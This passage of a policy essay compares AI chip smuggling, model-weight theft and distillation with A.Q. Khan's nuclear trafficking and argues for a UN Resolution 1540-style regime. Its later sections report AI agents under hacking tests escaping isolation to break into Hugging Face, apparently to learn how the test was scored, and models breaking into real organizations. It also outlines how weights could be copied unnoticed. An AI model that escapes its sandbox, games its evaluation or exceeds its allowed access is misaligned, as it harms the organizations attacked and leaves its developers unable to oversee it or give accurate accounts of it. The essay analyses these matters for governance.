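The rules the smugglers allegedly broke are also American. Libya violated a treaty when it bought centrifuges in secret, and the Security Council later required every government to act against private traffickers. But a company in China that buys restricted chips breaks no international agreement. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", although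 it expects companies there to take them into account.

Singapore therefore prosecutes the lies told to obtain the servers. This works when a buyer has deceived a supplier or made a false declaration. It would work less well if the supplier's own executives knew the truth, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, because there might be no victim of fraud.

#### Three governments and one company

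Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs AI data centers, shows how an investigation can slow down when it crosses borders. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, but its Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the American interest on June 24, when US officials came to check the company's chips. Nvidia, the American company that designed the chips, stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

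The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, so Singapore's police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had gone any further. The police say Super Micro, which supplied relevant servers, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the American authorities since July 2025 have produced little. This is Singapore's account, and Singapore has an interest in protecting its reputation as a trading hub. Still, none of the three governments could trace the servers from factory to final user using only its own records.

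In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they lacked evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia. AsiaOne reports in *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) that the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist anyway on November 23, and that Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country's investigation would continue. Megaspeed says it complies with American rules and has hired a law firm to count its chips.

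Even a complete count of chips might not show who is using them. American officials are also examining whether Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely in foreign data centers. A company in China can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them, whereas Khan's customers had to receive a centrifuge before they could use it.

#### A buyer that nobody can disarm

Libya was isolated and under sanctions, and it eventually handed over its equipment to improve relations with the United States and Britain. China, the other leading AI power, has no duty to give up the smuggled chips and would gain nothing by doing so. Arresting a smuggler therefore stops later shipments but does not recover the earlier ones.

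Speed matters more as a result. According to the indictment, the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, about 29 months later. That is much faster than the 16 years it took to seize Khan's cargo, but the investigators had an easier task because they were enforcing their own country's law against people and companies within its reach. A buyer who received chips in the first months could still have trained several generations of models before the arrests.

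### Copying a model

Smuggled chips have to be physically transported, which gives customs officers, auditors and informants a chance to notice them, whereas model weights can be sent over a network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transmit it in about four and a half hours.

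When someone copies a model, the owner still has it. A material balance would not detect the copying because nothing would be missing, and the only evidence might be an unusual entry in a computer log. There would also be no ship to stop, as there was with the BBC China, and no way to be sure of recovering every copy.

Copied weights also remove the obstacle that defeated Libya, which lacked the skills to run its centrifuges. A copied model already works, and a competent engineer can run it with standard software on standard chips.

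But the thief still needs chips to run the model at scale and skilled researchers to improve it, so chip controls remain useful after a theft. They do little against a thief who needs to run only a few copies, for instance to look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems.

#### Secrets and outputs

The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 involve companies' technical secrets and the outputs of their models, rather than stolen weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department said he copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. Khan also took centrifuge designs from an employer that trusted him. Like those designs, the Google documents would mainly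 help people who already had the skills to use them.

Another method, distillation, needs no insider. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model imitates some of the original's abilities without containing its weights. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

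That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match. As with Khan's orders for quantities too small to need a license, the pattern appears only when someone looks at them together. Anthropic also described resellers who, like Khan's middlemen in Dubai, acted as go-betweens, giving customers in China access they could not buy directly.

Anthropic's evidence deserves some caution because the company competes with the three developers and supports tighter chip controls, and because outsiders cannot examine its account records. It is unclear how much the copying helped, since the accused companies have capable researchers. Distillation may break a company's terms of service without breaking any criminal law, and it is hard to distinguish from heavy ordinary use. A treaty that banned it would have to define which patterns of questions are forbidden.

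Some developers also publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and no government can recall those.

### When the developer is not in control

Arms-control treaties assume that governments control the weapons they promise to limit. Private companies build the leading AI systems, so a government that signed an AI treaty would be promising to control the conduct of companies whose work it may not fully understand. Governments have done this before under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which relies on national laws to bind private chemical companies. But AI companies may understand less about what they have built than chemical companies, which generally know what their plants have produced.

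Twice in 2026, AI developers discovered what their systems had been doing only afterward. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to stay isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

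Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

Somebody decided to sell each of Khan's centrifuges, though investigators still argue about which Pakistani officials approved. As far as the published accounts show, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic decided to attack anyone in these incidents. If a foreign government had asked Washington on July 17 whether an American company was behind the attack on Hugging Face, an honest official could have checked with OpenAI and passed on a wrong answer. American diplomats also received wrong answers from the Soviets about germ weapons, but in that case somebody in Moscow knew the truth.

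The incidents are weak evidence that AI systems will permanently escape human control. They happened during tests in which the developers had given the agents hacking tasks, and a developer can shut down an agent that runs on the developer's own chips. An agent that copied its weights to other computers would be much harder to stop, for the same reasons that a stolen model is. The incidents do show that a developer can give an honest but wrong account of what its systems are doing, so verification would need records that someone outside the company could check.

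### A Resolution 1540 for AI

After Khan's exposure, Resolution 1540 required every UN member to pass and enforce laws against private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution for AI could address several of the gaps in these cases.

The most useful provision of a binding resolution would probably require every government to license the re-export of large quantities of advanced chips and keep records of who received them. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025, and the resolution would extend the practice to countries that do not enforce other governments' export rules. It could also oblige governments to answer one another's requests for sales records, which might have saved Singapore's police more than a year in the Megaspeed investigation.

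Governments could make stealing model weights a crime everywhere and set security standards for companies that hold the most capable models. Resolution 1540 already requires states to account for sensitive materials and physically protect them. An AI version would require restricted access, logs and outside testing.

For AI agents, governments could require developers to isolate risky tests, keep tamper-resistant records and report break-ins quickly. Requiring only developers to report would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. Victims would also have to report to the same authority, so it could compare an attack with the tests running at the time.

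#### What it would miss

The resolution would have little effect on governments that want the technology for themselves. Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors as those not acting under a state's lawful authority. A Chinese company that bought chips with its government's approval, or a laboratory that copied a foreign model on official orders, might fall outside that definition.

Governments would also struggle to agree on what counts as trafficking. Almost nobody claims that a private company has a right to make nuclear weapons, but buying a thousand AI chips is normal business. A compute limit would help only while it matched the technology. Malaysia took six years after Resolution 1540 to pass a comprehensive export-control law. If a country took that long to start enforcing a compute limit, and the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, as in the earlier example, the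 limit would be 64 times too high by the time enforcement began.

Distillation would mostly escape such a resolution because each exchange looks like a lawful purchase. Models whose weights are already public would mostly escape it too. Criminal law would fit the agent incidents poorly because it usually punishes intentional acts. Governments could instead punish developers for careless testing even if they meant no harm, as many countries do with industrial accidents.

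Either the United States or China could veto the resolution in the Security Council. China would have no reason to accept rules that helped Washington enforce limits on Chinese purchases. It might accept rules against model theft and runaway agents, because thieves could also steal its companies' models and a foreign developer's agents could break into their computer systems.
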